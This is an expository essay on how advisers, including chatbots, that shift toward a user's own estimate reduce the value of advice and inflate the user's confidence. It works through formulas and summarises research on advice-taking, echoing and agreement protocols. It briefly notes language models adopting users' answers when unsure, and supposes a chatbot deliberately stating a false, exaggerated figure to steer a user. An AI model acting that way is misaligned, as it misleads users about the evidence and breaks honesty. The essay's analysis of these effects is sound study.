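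The better adviser is twice as accurate as the judge, but a judge who gives it a weight of only 0.3 loses much of that advantage, and the adviser's movement removes most of the rest. When λ is 0.5, the judge's final error is 8.5 with this adviser and 8.6 with one that is only as accurate as the judge. Improving a model's blind estimates may therefore do little for users if the model also moves toward the users' own estimates.

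The over-trusting judge has the opposite problem. Following the poor adviser 80% of the way raises this judge's error from 10 to 16.1. When the adviser moves halfway toward the judge, the error falls back to 10, the same as with no advice.

### When movement helps

Plotted against k, the mean squared error is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at the best k. Movement lowers the net influence from w to w(1 − λ). It can help only if w is above the best k, which means that the judge gives the advice more weight than it deserves. Even then, too much movement overshoots. The final estimate improves as long as

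λ < 2(1 − best k / w)

and it improves most when λ = 1 − best k/w. For the over-trusting judge in the table, the ideal λ is 0.75, and any amount of movement up to full repetition is better than none. If the adviser were good enough to deserve a net influence of 0.6, the ideal λ would be only 0.25, and any λ above 0.5 would do harm.

Judges in ordinary experiments seldom meet this condition. The best weight for advice from an equally skilled adviser with unrelated errors is 0.5, and the average weight judges give advice across the literature is about 0.39. Some people give AI advice more weight than that. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, ran an online game in which 69 participants forecast figures for a city, saw advice and revised their forecasts. Participants who saw recommendations from two AI sources gave their own initial forecast only about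 a third of the weight. Whether that was too little depends on how good the recommendations were.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 863 people in which access to AI advice lowered the proportion of correct answers by about 17 percentage points, or by 11 when something was at stake. The questions had right and wrong answers, so the result can't be used to calculate w, but it shows that advice can make a judge less accurate in practice as well as in theory.

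Movement would protect such people only if it were largest where the adviser is least reliable. An adviser that moves equally far on every question protects users from its bad estimates but also deprives them of its good ones. Moving further on some questions can be justified when the judge's estimate is good evidence, but to do this the adviser needs information about its own accuracy and the judge's.

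When the judge gives advice too little weight, the ideal λ is negative. An adviser aiming only for an accurate final estimate would then exaggerate. Liu and Sinchaisri's mathematical model includes such an adviser, which pushes its recommendation past its target to offset the judge's prior belief. In the running example, an adviser that knew the true value was 110 would have to answer 180 to bring the judge there. A chatbot that did this would be deliberately giving a false answer, and users who found out would have good reason to trust it less.

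### When judge and adviser share errors

The cases in the table assume that ρ is 0, which is optimistic for people and language models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared the errors of people and models on forecasting and social science questions and found them positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors that others may have missed weakened the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

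When ρ is 0.5, the equally skilled pair has a typical error of 8.9 with a λ of 0 and 9.3 with a λ of 0.5. The lowest possible typical error is 8.7. Shared errors reduce what the judge can gain from advice, so they also reduce how much of that gain movement can remove. But the proportion lost is the same at either value of ρ, with movement removing 39% of the reduction in mean squared error that the unmoved advice would have brought.

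For unequal pairs, the correlation also changes how much influence the adviser should have. At a ρ of 0.5, the best k for the better adviser rises from 0.8 to 1, so the judge should adopt the adviser's blind estimate. For the poor adviser it falls from 0.2 to 0, so the judge should ignore the advice. In general, the judge should give advice positive weight only if ρ is smaller than σ_J/σ_A. Byun and Wilder derive a related condition for someone who doesn't know how accurate an AI system is. The more the system's errors overlap with the person's, the more accurate the system or the less accurate the person must be for any way of using its advice to be guaranteed to help.

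People often fail to allow for such overlap. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who treats an AI recommendation as independent even though both draw on some of the same evidence. For instance, a doctor may count a test result twice because they don't realize the AI's recommendation already takes it into account. When the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, this double counting makes decisions worse than they would have been without the AI.

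An adaptive adviser also makes its errors overlap with the judge's. Suppose the two are equally skilled and their errors are unrelated before the adviser sees the judge's estimate. If the adviser then moves halfway toward the judge, the error in its advice has a correlation of about 0.71 with the judge's error. This overlap comes from the judge's answer rather than from shared evidence, and it affects the final estimate less. It holds the judge back from moving toward the advice instead of pushing them too far.

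The damage from movement is also limited. Mean squared error follows a U-shaped curve as the weight on the advice changes, and this curve lies below a straight line drawn between any two of its points. An adaptation weight of λ can therefore remove at most a share λ of the reduction in mean squared error that the advice would have produced without movement. Advice that would have helped if the adviser had not moved still helps after the move, unless λ is 1. This limit applies to the estimate, not to the judge's confidence in it.

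The ceiling also assumes that the judge's weight of advice stays the same when the advice moves closer, which may not be true. Yaniv's more knowledgeable judges gave near advice about twice as much weight as far advice. If a λ of 0.5 were enough to turn far advice into near advice, the doubled weight would offset the halved distance, and the final estimate would be almost the same as if the advice had not moved. The less knowledgeable judges showed no such pattern, so this offset may not occur for the people who most need advice.

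### People who include their own number when they ask

The same problem arises between people. Someone who wants to know how long a project will take can ask an open question, or can add "Do you think eight weeks is enough?", which gives the adviser an anchor. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, studied how often people do this, why they do it and how it harms them. They ran five studies, registering their plans in advance, with 6,981 participants in all, and also examined requests for advice from everyday life.

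Across these samples, people who asked for a number included their own 20 to 50% of the time. Some of the requests came from a personal finance forum on Reddit. *Seeking Advice from Others*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, gives the example of a user who asked how large a down payment to make on a car and whether $4,000 was enough. Of the more than 800 posts the researchers analysed, 30 to 40% included the writer's own thinking, according to RealKM's *How to avoid anchors and get truly independent advice* (2025).

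People include their own estimate when asking for advice mainly because they want to make a good impression. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports a study in which participants estimated the height of the Chicago Tribune building, said what their goal would be in seeking a second opinion, and chose a question from a list. Some of the questions contained an estimate, such as "I think that the building is 650 feet. What do you think?" Overall, 40% of participants chose one of these questions. The share was three quarters among those who wanted to appear competent and one quarter among those who wanted to avoid influencing the adviser.

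These participants named their own goals, so the gap could partly reflect other differences between them. But RealKM describes another experiment in which participants imagined being managers who needed a cost estimate, and those prompted to appear diligent or capable were more likely to add a guess. Reif and colleagues found that including a guess improves the impression people make. Many of those who included one seem to have known the drawback, since RealKM reports that they later advised other people to leave their numbers out.

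When an adviser shifts toward the user's estimate, averaging the two improves accuracy less. Reif and colleagues found that people who included a number when asking for advice benefited less from combining opinions, because the number introduced a shared source of error. In a study that RealKM describes, participants estimated a building's height with the help of six advisers. Those who had included their own guess gave less accurate answers because the advisers' replies were too similar.

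Extending the one-round model shows how large such a loss could be. In this example, the initial estimates of the judge and all six advisers have a typical error of 10, their errors are unrelated, and the judge averages all seven final numbers. If the advisers don't move, the average has a typical error of 3.8. If each adviser moves halfway toward the judge's number, the error is 6.0, slightly worse than the 5.8 the judge would get with only two independent advisers. Adding more advisers cannot bring it below 5, because every reply contains half of the judge's error. These figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate what happened in the study, where the advisers may have moved more or less than halfway.

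Advice is less accurate when the judge's own estimate is further from the true value. In the Harvard programme's summary, people who offered more extreme anchors received less accurate advice. The same holds in the model, because the advice takes on a share λ of the judge's error. If the judge in the running example had said 20 instead of 80, an adviser with a λ of 0.6 would have answered 60, which is 50 below the true value.

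People who ask only one adviser stand to lose the most when that adviser moves toward their estimate, because the first extra opinion is the most valuable. Soll, one of the paper's three authors, asks his classes how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a large water bottle. The answer is $69, and a single guess misses by $45 on average. Averaging two people's guesses reduces the miss to $35, and averaging three reduces it to $30. Larrick (2026) makes the same general point in a talk abstract, *Including anchors when seeking advice*, writing that accuracy improves most in going from one judgment to two.

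People may give their own numbers to chatbots less often than to other people, because they may care less about looking competent to a machine. But Larrick also names effortful deliberation as a reason for including a number, and that reason doesn't depend on wanting to impress anyone. Wharton's *Jessica Reif* page describes a follow-up in which people who had thought harder about a decision were more likely to anchor their adviser.

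Reif and colleagues also tested a way for people to look prepared without giving an anchor, which they call a preparation signal. The person mentions having worked out an estimate but does not reveal it. Roberto (2025), in *How to Ask for Advice (and Why Many Ask Incorrectly)*, quotes an example from the paper in which a person says they have calculated what seems reasonable but would like to hear the adviser's view. Reif and colleagues concluded that such a signal may impress the adviser about as much as sharing the number would, while leaving the adviser's judgment independent.

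## When is it right for an adviser to move toward the judge?

An adviser has good reason to move toward the judge when the judge knows something the adviser doesn't. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, give the example of a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor can observe how a patient reacts to touch, which is hard to enter into a computer. If their estimates of the patient's risk differ, part of the difference may come from what the doctor noticed, and a model that ignored the doctor's estimate would lose that information.

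Whether the movement improves the final estimate also depends on whether the judge knows that it happened.

### How far the adviser should move

If the adviser wants its advice to be as accurate as possible, and its errors are independent of the judge's, the error formula for the judge's final estimate applies with the roles exchanged. The mean squared error of the advice is

(1 − λ)²σ_A² + λ²σ_J²

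and it is lowest when

best λ = σ_A² / (σ_J² + σ_A²)

The less accurate an adviser is, the further it should move toward the judge's estimate. If the judge's typical error is 10, an equally accurate adviser should move halfway. An adviser with a typical error of 5 should move a fifth of the way, and one with a typical error of 20 should move four fifths of the way. The advice itself then has the lowest possible error for each pair of judge and adviser.

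If λ is more than twice its best value, the advice is worse than if the adviser had not moved at all. The adviser with an error of 5 improves its advice by moving less than two fifths of the way to the judge's estimate, but moving further makes the advice worse than not moving. When the adviser and judge share errors, the adviser may have no reason to move, as is the case for this adviser when the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

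### Counting the judge's estimate twice

When judge and adviser both have a typical error of 10, the best pooled estimate is the midpoint, and a judge who receives it should adopt it unchanged. A judge who mistakes it for an independent opinion will probably average it with their own estimate again. The judge's original estimate then gets 75% of the weight instead of 50%, and the typical error rises from 7.1 to 7.9. For example, if the judge's estimate is 80 and the adviser's is 120, the pooled advice is 100, and averaging again gives 90.

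The calculation comes out right only if exactly one of the two does the pooling:

| Advice | Error if the judge adopts it | Error if the judge averages it with their own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Blind estimate | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Pooled estimate | 7.1 | 7.9 |

The judge's worst mistake is to adopt a blind estimate believing it is pooled, since this discards the judge's own knowledge. The judge can't tell from the number alone which kind of advice it is, so the adviser must say what it has already taken into account. It is enough to say, "My own estimate was 120, and giving your 80 equal weight makes it 100." The judge can then adopt 100, or change the weights if they have better grounds for their 80 than the adviser assumed.

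### Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

Economists have studied a more ambitious way to pool information, in which two people state their estimates, revise them, and state them again. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves the theorem that this work builds on. In the theorem, two people have the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Each then receives private evidence and forms a new probability for some event. If these new probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on.

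The proof starts from all the situations compatible with what is common knowledge. If one person would state the probability q₁ in every one of them, whatever their private evidence, then q₁ is also the probability of the event across all of them together. The same argument gives q₂ for the other person. Since both people have the same prior and the set of situations is the same for both, q₁ and q₂ are equal.

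Aumann illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias. Both people start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, the first puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and the second puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

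*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how two such people can reach agreement just by talking. If each could have observed only finitely many things, and they take turns stating and revising their probabilities, they reach the same number after finitely many steps. A puzzle with four boxes, adapted from another of Aumann's examples, illustrates this. Boxes 1 and 4 contain a prize, and boxes 2 and 3 are empty. Someone picks a box at random, tells the judge only whether it is one of the first two or the last two, and tells the adviser only whether it is box 4. Suppose it is box 1.

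1. The judge knows that it is box 1 or 2, and puts the probability of a prize at 1/2. The adviser learns nothing from this, because the judge would have said the same about boxes 3 and 4.
2. The adviser knows that it is box 1, 2 or 3, and says 1/3. This tells the judge that it isn't box 4.
3. The judge already knew that, and repeats 1/2.
4. The repetition is informative. If the judge had been choosing between boxes 3 and 4, the adviser's answer would have left only box 3, and the judge would have dropped to 0. The adviser concludes that it is box 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2.

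The adviser ends up repeating the judge's exact number (λ = 1) and is right to do so. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also show that two people can repeat the same conflicting numbers for any number of steps before they suddenly agree. A person who doesn't change their estimate after hearing advice may therefore be reasoning well.

These theorems assume a great deal. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) lists four assumptions that Aumann uses in his proof but leaves out of his statement of the theorem, including common knowledge that both people share a prior and that each updates on it correctly. Aumann notes that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias.

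### Agreement between a person and a model

Collina and colleagues replace perfect reasoning with a much weaker condition that a computer can enforce. In their protocol, a model and a person face a long series of cases. In each case, the model states a probability, the person replies with their own, and they alternate until the two numbers differ by less than a chosen margin, ε. Both then learn the outcome.

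The condition is called conversation calibration. It requires that when the doctor has just said 40% and the model then estimates 60%, the patient has the disease in 60% of such cases. This must hold for every pair of numbers and in every round, and the doctor's replies to the model must meet the same standard. A model that lowered its estimate from 60% to 50% just to be closer to the doctor's estimate would fail, because the disease would still be present in 60% of those cases.

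This condition is enough for conversation to improve accuracy. In the cases where the doctor says 40% and the model correctly says 60%, the doctor's number has a mean squared error of 0.28 and the model's has 0.24. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the gap between 0.4 and 0.6. A calibrated reply that differs from the previous number by at least ε lowers the mean squared error in those cases by at least ε². While at least a share δ of all conversations are still going, each round therefore lowers the average error across all conversations by at least δε². The error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so this can continue for at most 1/(δε²) rounds. By then the two sides must have agreed in all but a share δ of cases, and the numbers they end with are more accurate on average than the first number either of them stated.

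The guarantee as it stands is too loose to be much use in practice. When ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, or 2,000 allowing for imperfect calibration. The number of cases the proof needs grows with 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion at these values, before any constant factor. These are worst-case figures, and real conversations could settle much sooner.

Collina and colleagues' more useful result is a way to convert any predictive model into one that becomes conversation calibrated over time, however the person behaves. The converted model opens with the original model's prediction, so the person always sees a blind estimate. Later in the conversation, it relies on the outcomes of past cases where the person gave a similar number at the same stage.

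The guarantee of agreement still requires the person to be calibrated too, and people who discount advice generally aren't. If the judge and adviser are equally skilled and the judge moves only 30% of the way toward the advice, the truth will on average lie further toward the advice than the judge's revised estimate. Collina and colleagues did not test the protocol with people.

Even calibrated agreement can leave information unused. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case equivalent to tossing two fair coins, with a prize if they land differently. If the judge sees one coin and the adviser sees the other, both put the chance of a prize at 50% and agree immediately, although together they know the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis had found that such failures are rare for perfect reasoners who exchange exact probabilities, but people and chatbots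 tend to give round numbers, which reveal less about the evidence behind them.

*Collaborative Prediction* gives a condition under which the exchange does combine what the two sides know. The condition is that whenever their combined information would predict better than a constant guess, at least one side's information would do so by itself, if only slightly. The coins don't meet this condition because neither is useful without the other. When it holds, a long enough exchange produces predictions about as good as those of the best rule in a chosen family of rules that use both sides' information, such as weighted sums of everything either side observed. The paper also proves that a single exchange isn't always enough, because in some cases no formula for combining the two sides' best separate predictions can match that rule.

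### Pooling and echoing

Pooling means moving toward the judge's number as far as it adds information. Echoing means moving toward it regardless. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, separate the two in a formula for agents that exchange probabilities. In slightly different notation, it is

report = ½ + c(p − ½) + s(q − ½)

Here q is the previous speaker's probability, and p is what the current speaker should conclude after taking q into account, so p already includes all the legitimate influence of q. The constant c makes the report too extreme or too mild, and s is the strength of the echo. If q is 70%, p is 40%, c is 1 and s is 0.5, the speaker reports 50%.

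In the simplified setting that Shi and colleagues analyse, a listener can recover p if they see both q and the report and have enough past outcomes to learn from. This holds however strong the echo is, unless c is 0, in which case the report contains only the previous speaker's number.

They also tried the correction on mazes in which two AI agents each saw half of the map. When the researchers distorted the messages of small trained models by altering their confidence and adding an echo, success fell from round to round. A correction that used the current and previous messages together reversed nearly all of the decline. With four GPT models that stated their probabilities in words, the same method at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds. But much of that gain may have been unrelated to echoing. Moving up or left was seldom correct in these mazes, and for GPT-5.4 nano,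 a crude rule that overrode any preference for those moves worked about as well as the correction.

It usually takes many questions to tell whether an adviser is pooling or echoing, since either can turn 120 into 100 on a single question. An adviser that pools moves in proportion to the judge's information, so it moves further for a homeowner who has just had a valuation than for one who is guessing. It would also give the user's estimate the same weight as a stranger's (the BASIL comparison), unless the user had better evidence. An adviser that echoes moves just as far for a judge who knows nothing. If the adviser's typical error is 10 and the judge's is 30, the best λ is 0.1, and moving halfway raises the error of the advice from 10 to 15.8.

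Pooling information also requires both sides to move. In Aumann's coin example, both people move to 1/2 because each has learned about a toss they didn't see. If the person who saw tails simply adopted the other's 2/3, they would still agree, but the toss that came up tails would have no effect on the result. In the box example, when the box is number 3, the judge can't tell whether it is 3 or 4 and says 1/2. If the adviser answers 1/3, the judge can rule out box 4 and conclude correctly that there is no prize, but if the adviser repeats 1/2, the judge still can't tell which box it is. One side may rightly do all the moving in a particular conversation, as the adviser did with box 1, but an adviser that does so on every question gives its own information no weight.

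### Can an adviser know how good the judge is?

The best λ depends on σ_J, but a chatbot usually has no direct way of knowing how accurate its user is. Aumann's paper contains a version of this problem. Suppose each person tosses the coin four times, and one gets three heads while the other gets one. Their probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3, the same as after a single toss, so neither can tell how many tosses the other's probability is based on. Aumann observes that each may then give more weight to their own tosses.

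An adviser often needs only a rough idea of the judge's accuracy to improve its advice by moving toward the judge. Suppose an adviser with a typical error of 10 assumes that the judge is equally accurate and moves halfway toward the judge's estimate. If the judge's typical error is really 14, the advice has a typical error of 8.6, when 8.1 was possible. If it is really 7, the advice has an error of 6.1, when 5.7 was possible. Moving halfway makes the advice less accurate than the adviser's own estimate only when the judge's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the adviser's. But users who know much less than the chatbot could easily have errors that large.

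With repeated use, the adviser can estimate how accurate the judge is. Collina and colleagues' converted model does this from outcomes, which suits a clinic that later finds out whether each patient was ill. Even without outcomes, the adviser can learn something from the gap between the judge's estimates and its own blind estimates. If their errors are independent, the average squared gap is σ_J² + σ_A², where σ_J and σ_A are the typical errors of the judge and the adviser. For example, if the adviser's typical error is known to be 10 and the typical gap is about 32, the judge's typical error is about 30. Shared errors would narrow the gap and make the judge look more accurate than they are.

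None of this helps when a stranger asks a single question, but the adviser can still ask how the judge arrived at the number. If the coin tossers reported "three heads out of four" and "one head out of four" instead of 2/3 and 1/3, they could add up the tosses and both get 1/2 without judging each other's reliability. Similarly, a user who says that 80 came from last year's invoice gives the adviser evidence to weigh. If the user can give no reason, the adviser has little basis for choosing any particular λ, and does better to give its blind estimate and say how far off that estimate is likely to be.

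## What does agreement from an adaptive adviser do to the judge's confidence?

Judges usually become more confident when an adviser agrees with them, which is reasonable if the adviser reached its answer independently. An adviser that shifts toward the judge's estimate agrees more often, so each agreement is weaker evidence that the judge is right. A judge who doesn't know about the shift will become too confident, and may have a worse sense of their own accuracy than they would without advice.

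### How much confidence agreement justifies

Suppose a judge and an adviser answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the other. They are both right on 490 questions (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong on 90 (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree on 580. The judge is right on 490 of those 580, so agreement should raise the judge's confidence from 70% to 84%. On the other 420 questions, each is right half the time, so disagreement should lower the judge's confidence to 50%.

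Now suppose the adviser repeats the judge's answer on a random 500 of the 1,000 questions. They agree on all 500, and the judge is right on 350 of them. On the other 500, the adviser answers independently, and they are both right on 245 and both wrong on 45. In total they agree on 790 questions, and the judge is right on 595 of those, so agreement justifies only 75% confidence.

Disagreement still lowers the judge's confidence to 50%, because the adviser disagrees only when it gives its own opinion. But there are now 210 disagreements instead of 420, so the judge gets half as many warnings.

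The general rule is simplest in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If the adviser repeats the judge on a share r of questions and is otherwise right with probability a, then

odds after agreement = odds before × [r + (1 − r)a] / [r + (1 − r)(1 − a)]

odds after disagreement = odds before × (1 − a) / a

When a = 0.7, agreement multiplies the odds by 2.33 if r = 0, by 1.31 if r = 0.5, and by 1 if r = 1. The second formula doesn't contain r.

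The last column of the table shows the Brier score (lower is better) of a judge who treats every answer as an independent opinion, and so always states 84% confidence after agreement and 50% after disagreement. A judge who gets no advice and always states 70% has a Brier score of 0.210.

| Share of answers that repeat the judge | How often they agree | Confidence that agreement justifies | Brier score of the unsuspecting judge |
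|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 84% | 0.181 |
| 25% | 69% | 79% | 0.194 |
| 50% | 79% | 75% | 0.206 |
| 75% | 90% | 72% | 0.218 |
| 100% | 100% | 70% | 0.231 |

When the adviser repeats the judge's answer half the time, this judge is overconfident by 9 percentage points on every question where the two agree. Once the adviser does so more than about 58% of the time, the judge would have scored better without advice. The accuracy of numerical estimates is better protected, because advice that would have improved an estimate can't make it worse if the adviser shifts toward the judge.

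The judge's answers are right 70% of the time in every row, because when an equally accurate judge and adviser disagree, the judge has no reason to prefer either answer. Advice here helps only by showing the judge which answers to trust, and repetition makes it less useful for that.

The calculation assumes that the adviser repeats the judge's answer equally often on easy and hard questions. Language models tend to adopt the user's answer more often when their confidence is low, so their agreement may be least informative on the hard questions that people most want help with.

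### When the advice is a number

Two numerical estimates rarely match exactly, so the judge has to go by how close they are. Suppose the judge and adviser each have a typical error of 10, and their errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If the two estimates are a distance d apart, the judge's initial estimate has a typical error of

√(50 + d²/4)

The 50 is the mean squared error of the midpoint, which for normal errors is the same however far apart the estimates are. The judge's estimate is d/2 from the midpoint, which adds d²/4. If the advice matches the judge's estimate exactly, the judge's typical error is 7.1. At a distance of 14, which is typical for two such people, it is about 10, and at 30 it is 16.6. A judge who keeps their initial estimate is therefore right to be more confident when independent advice is close.

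If the judge says 80 and an independent adviser says 85, the judge's typical error is 7.5. But if the adviser's blind estimate was 90 and it moved halfway toward the judge, the original estimates were 10 apart and the judge's typical error is 8.7. If the adviser always repeats the judge's number, the judge's typical error stays at 10, the same as without advice, but a judge who doesn't know the adviser is doing this believes it is 7.1.

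A judge who always moves to the midpoint, and who knows how accurate they and the adviser are, should be equally confident whether the advice is close to their own estimate or far from it, because the midpoint's typical error is 7.1 either way. But people seldom know how accurate both parties are, so they can reasonably take close agreement as a sign that the question is easy.

### Close advice changes confidence more than the estimate

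Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, measured both responses in six experiments with 344 people. In the first experiment, 27 students estimated the distances between 60 pairs of European capitals and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw advice that a computer had produced by raising or lowering their own estimate by 5 to 75%, but they were told it came from a person who had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier study.

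When the advice was only 5% away from their initial estimate, students kept that estimate about 80% of the time. But their confidence rose more than it did after any other advice, by about 0.9 points according to the fitted curve. Confidence did not rise detectably when the advice was more than 35 to 40% away. Results were similar in the other experiments, which used calories and historical dates, although in one of them the link between closeness and confidence was clear only when the adviser was supposed to be competent.

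These judges gained confidence from numbers that contained no information about the true answer. Much the same happens to a user whose chatbot repeats their estimate with a small change. The judges' reaction was reasonable given what they had been told, since a close estimate from a skilled stranger would have been good evidence. Schultze and colleagues note that such gains in confidence are justified only if the two estimates are independent and neither person is strongly biased.

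The experiments also complicate the earlier finding that some judges give more weight to advice close to their own estimate. Across all six, the average weight was about 0.14 when the advice was 5% away from the judge's estimate, rose to about 0.3 at about 60%, and then declined slightly. Schultze and colleagues argue that Yaniv missed the low weights for close advice because he sorted advice into three broad bands.

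An adviser that moves very close to the judge's estimate may therefore lose influence in two ways, because its advice keeps little of the original disagreement and the judge gives that advice less weight. Suppose the adviser's blind estimate is 60% away from the judge's, and the adviser moves nine tenths of the distance. The advice is then only 6% away, and the weight the judge gives it falls from about 0.3 to 0.16. Since the advice keeps only a tenth of the original difference, the net influence of the blind estimate falls from about 0.3 to 0.016. The judge hardly changes their estimate but feels that the advice has confirmed it.

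People respond similarly to real opinions. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) showed 59 participants another person's estimate and confidence on each of 15 general knowledge questions. When the two estimates were within about 30% of each other, participants tended to keep their own, however confident the other person was, and to become more confident in it. When the estimates were moderately far apart, participants were more likely to change theirs, but their confidence mostly stayed the same. When the estimates were very far apart, participants who had started much more confident than the other person often became less confident.

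Moussaïd and colleagues found that high confidence became a less reliable sign of accuracy after people had seen someone else's answer. This happened even though the other person had answered alone, so an estimate close to the participant's own was real evidence. Before seeing the other answer, participants who gave the highest of six confidence ratings had a good or very good estimate 80% of the time, although lower ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Afterwards, the errors of very confident people were more spread out. Moussaïd and colleagues conclude that confidence had become a sign of consensus.

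### Opinions chosen because they agree

In a 2009 study, Yaniv and colleagues tested whether people allow for how advice was selected. Participants estimated the calories in measured portions of food, such as a cup of yogurt, and rated their confidence. They then saw three other people's estimates, gave a final estimate and a new confidence rating, and could bet on being accurate. They also earned a bonus for accuracy.

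The study chose the three opinions in one of two ways, and participants saw a heading on the screen stating which one applied. According to the headings, which the blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence* quotes, the opinions came from a pool of 100 estimates by earlier participants. On half the trials the opinions were drawn at random, and on the other half they were the three closest to the participant's own initial estimate. The closest opinions depended on the participant, because a different initial estimate would have led to different advisers.

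Such a selection gives the judge very little information, because a pool of 100 estimates will contain three that are close to almost any plausible guess, right or wrong. Yet confidence rose only after the dependent opinions. Participants bet on their final estimate 58% of the time after seeing them, compared with 42% after the random ones, even though the dependent opinions were followed by less accurate final estimates.

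Yaniv and colleagues report that participants knew how the opinions had been chosen, and suggest that people attend to whether opinions are consistent but neglect whether they are independent. People also undervalue independent opinions that appear to conflict, even though conflicting errors cancel out.

The dependent opinions were close to the judge's estimate and to each other, so we can't tell from the study which kind of closeness raised confidence. Schultze and colleagues' experiments used only one adviser at a time, which suggests that closeness to the judge's estimate is enough. Unlike an adaptive adviser, the people who gave the dependent opinions didn't alter their estimates. In both cases, though, the judge sees numbers near their own because of the estimate they gave first.

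People may also be less confident when they have no estimate of their own for the advice to confirm. In three studies by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), participants who could not form an estimate before seeing other people's were more accurate but less confident than those who could.

### Counting the same source several times

When an adviser repeats a judge's own opinion, both opinions come from the same source. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, studied a similar situation in five experiments, each with 240 people. In the first, participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that it would. One group read four positive articles, each citing a different expert, and one negative article citing a fifth. Another group read the same articles, but all four positive ones cited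 the same expert. A third group read only one positive and one negative article.

The second group responded like the first, although it should have responded like the third if people counted experts. The table shows how much higher ratings were with four positive articles than with one.

| Experiment | Rise with four separate sources (points) | Rise with one source repeated four times (points) |
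|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| News articles, with participants asked to identify the sources before rating | 14 | 11 |
| News articles, only participants who had said separate sources were more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News articles on a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

In the first four experiments, the difference between separate and repeated sources was not statistically significant. Participants identified the cited sources well above chance, so they hadn't overlooked the repetition. Some may have reasonably treated the repetition as extra evidence, because several journalists citing the same expert could mean they had checked the expert's credentials. Yousif and colleagues used student essays to make this inference less likely, but participants could still have assumed the students chose the most convincing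 source.

The fourth experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. Half of the participants had said beforehand that separate sources were more believable, and their ratings rose 6 points less when one source was repeated. That comparison included only about 80 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

The bear experiment is clear evidence that people can discount repetition. When four articles relied on one student's report about whether there was a bear, readers gave them little more weight than a single article. Repeating a witness's account obviously adds no new observation, but four articles about an economy may seem to add four analyses. A chatbot's answer may be more like the articles about an economy, because it usually comes with reasons that look like the chatbot's own work, even if the conclusion came from the user.

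### Agreement among several AI advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) examined whether consulting more AI advisers helps. In the study, 348 people made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or would want a second date, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI explained its answer and was right on exactly 70% of the test cases.

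Small panels of AIs made people more accurate than a single AI did, but larger panels brought no further gain. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. The AIs never saw the participants' answers, but they weren't fully independent of each other, because they were simple statistical models all trained on the same 500 cases.

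Adaptive advisers would make a consensus even less informative. Suppose a judge and three advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and all three advisers agree with the judge. If the advisers are independent, the judge can be 97% confident. If each adviser repeats the judge's answer half the time, but on different questions, the judge can be 84% confident, about the same as after agreement from one independent adviser. If they all repeat the judge on the same questions, the judge can be only 75% confident, the same as after agreement from one adaptive adviser. Chatbots with similar training could well come close to this last case.

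When advisers sometimes repeat the judge's own answer, the judge should give a disagreement much more weight than an agreement. Suppose two of three advisers agree with the judge and the third disagrees. If all three are independent, the judge should be 84% confident. If each repeats the judge half the time, on different questions, the judge should be only 63% confident, because the repetition makes the two agreements weaker evidence but leaves the disagreement at full value.

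### Could the extra confidence be justified?

Most of these experiments show that confidence rises, but not that judges become overconfident. A confidence rating of 6 out of 7 isn't a probability, so researchers can't check it against how often the judge is right. Yaniv and colleagues' result is stronger evidence of overconfidence because confidence and accuracy moved in opposite directions, but their betting rates don't measure calibration either.

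*The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) comes closer by looking at the probabilities people give to all the possible answers, as well as their best guess. When a good adviser largely agreed with a person, the person's best guess and its accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence rose significantly. In effect, the person narrows the range of answers they consider likely without moving its centre, so the range can't include the truth more often than before. People are typically overconfident already, and agreement can make this worse. The paper also identifies circumstances in which advice reduces overconfidence.

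The judge's errors could also cancel out, because people who underuse advice when they revise an estimate may also gain too little confidence from agreement. In the 70% example, a judge who made half the proper adjustment on a logarithmic scale, multiplying their odds by 1.53 instead of 2.33, would state 78% confidence after agreement. That is 6 points too low with an independent adviser and 3 points too high with one that repeats the judge half the time. If judges typically react this weakly, moderate movement by the adviser would do little harm to their calibration.

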